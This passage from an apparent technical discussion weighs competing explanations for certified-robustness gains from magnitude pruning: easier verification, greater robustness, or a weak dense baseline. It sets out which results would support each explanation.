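| Easier verification | The new certificates are mostly for undecided images, and the gain shrinks with a longer time limit |
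| Greater robustness | Many new certificates are for images on which the dense network had a counterexample |

More than one of these explanations could be true. If magnitude pruning added seven points with an overly strong certified loss but less than one after tuning, a weak baseline would explain most of the gains Li and colleagues found. If pruning still added three points to tuned networks under both losses, and the matched dense networks gained less, sparsity itself would be the better explanation.
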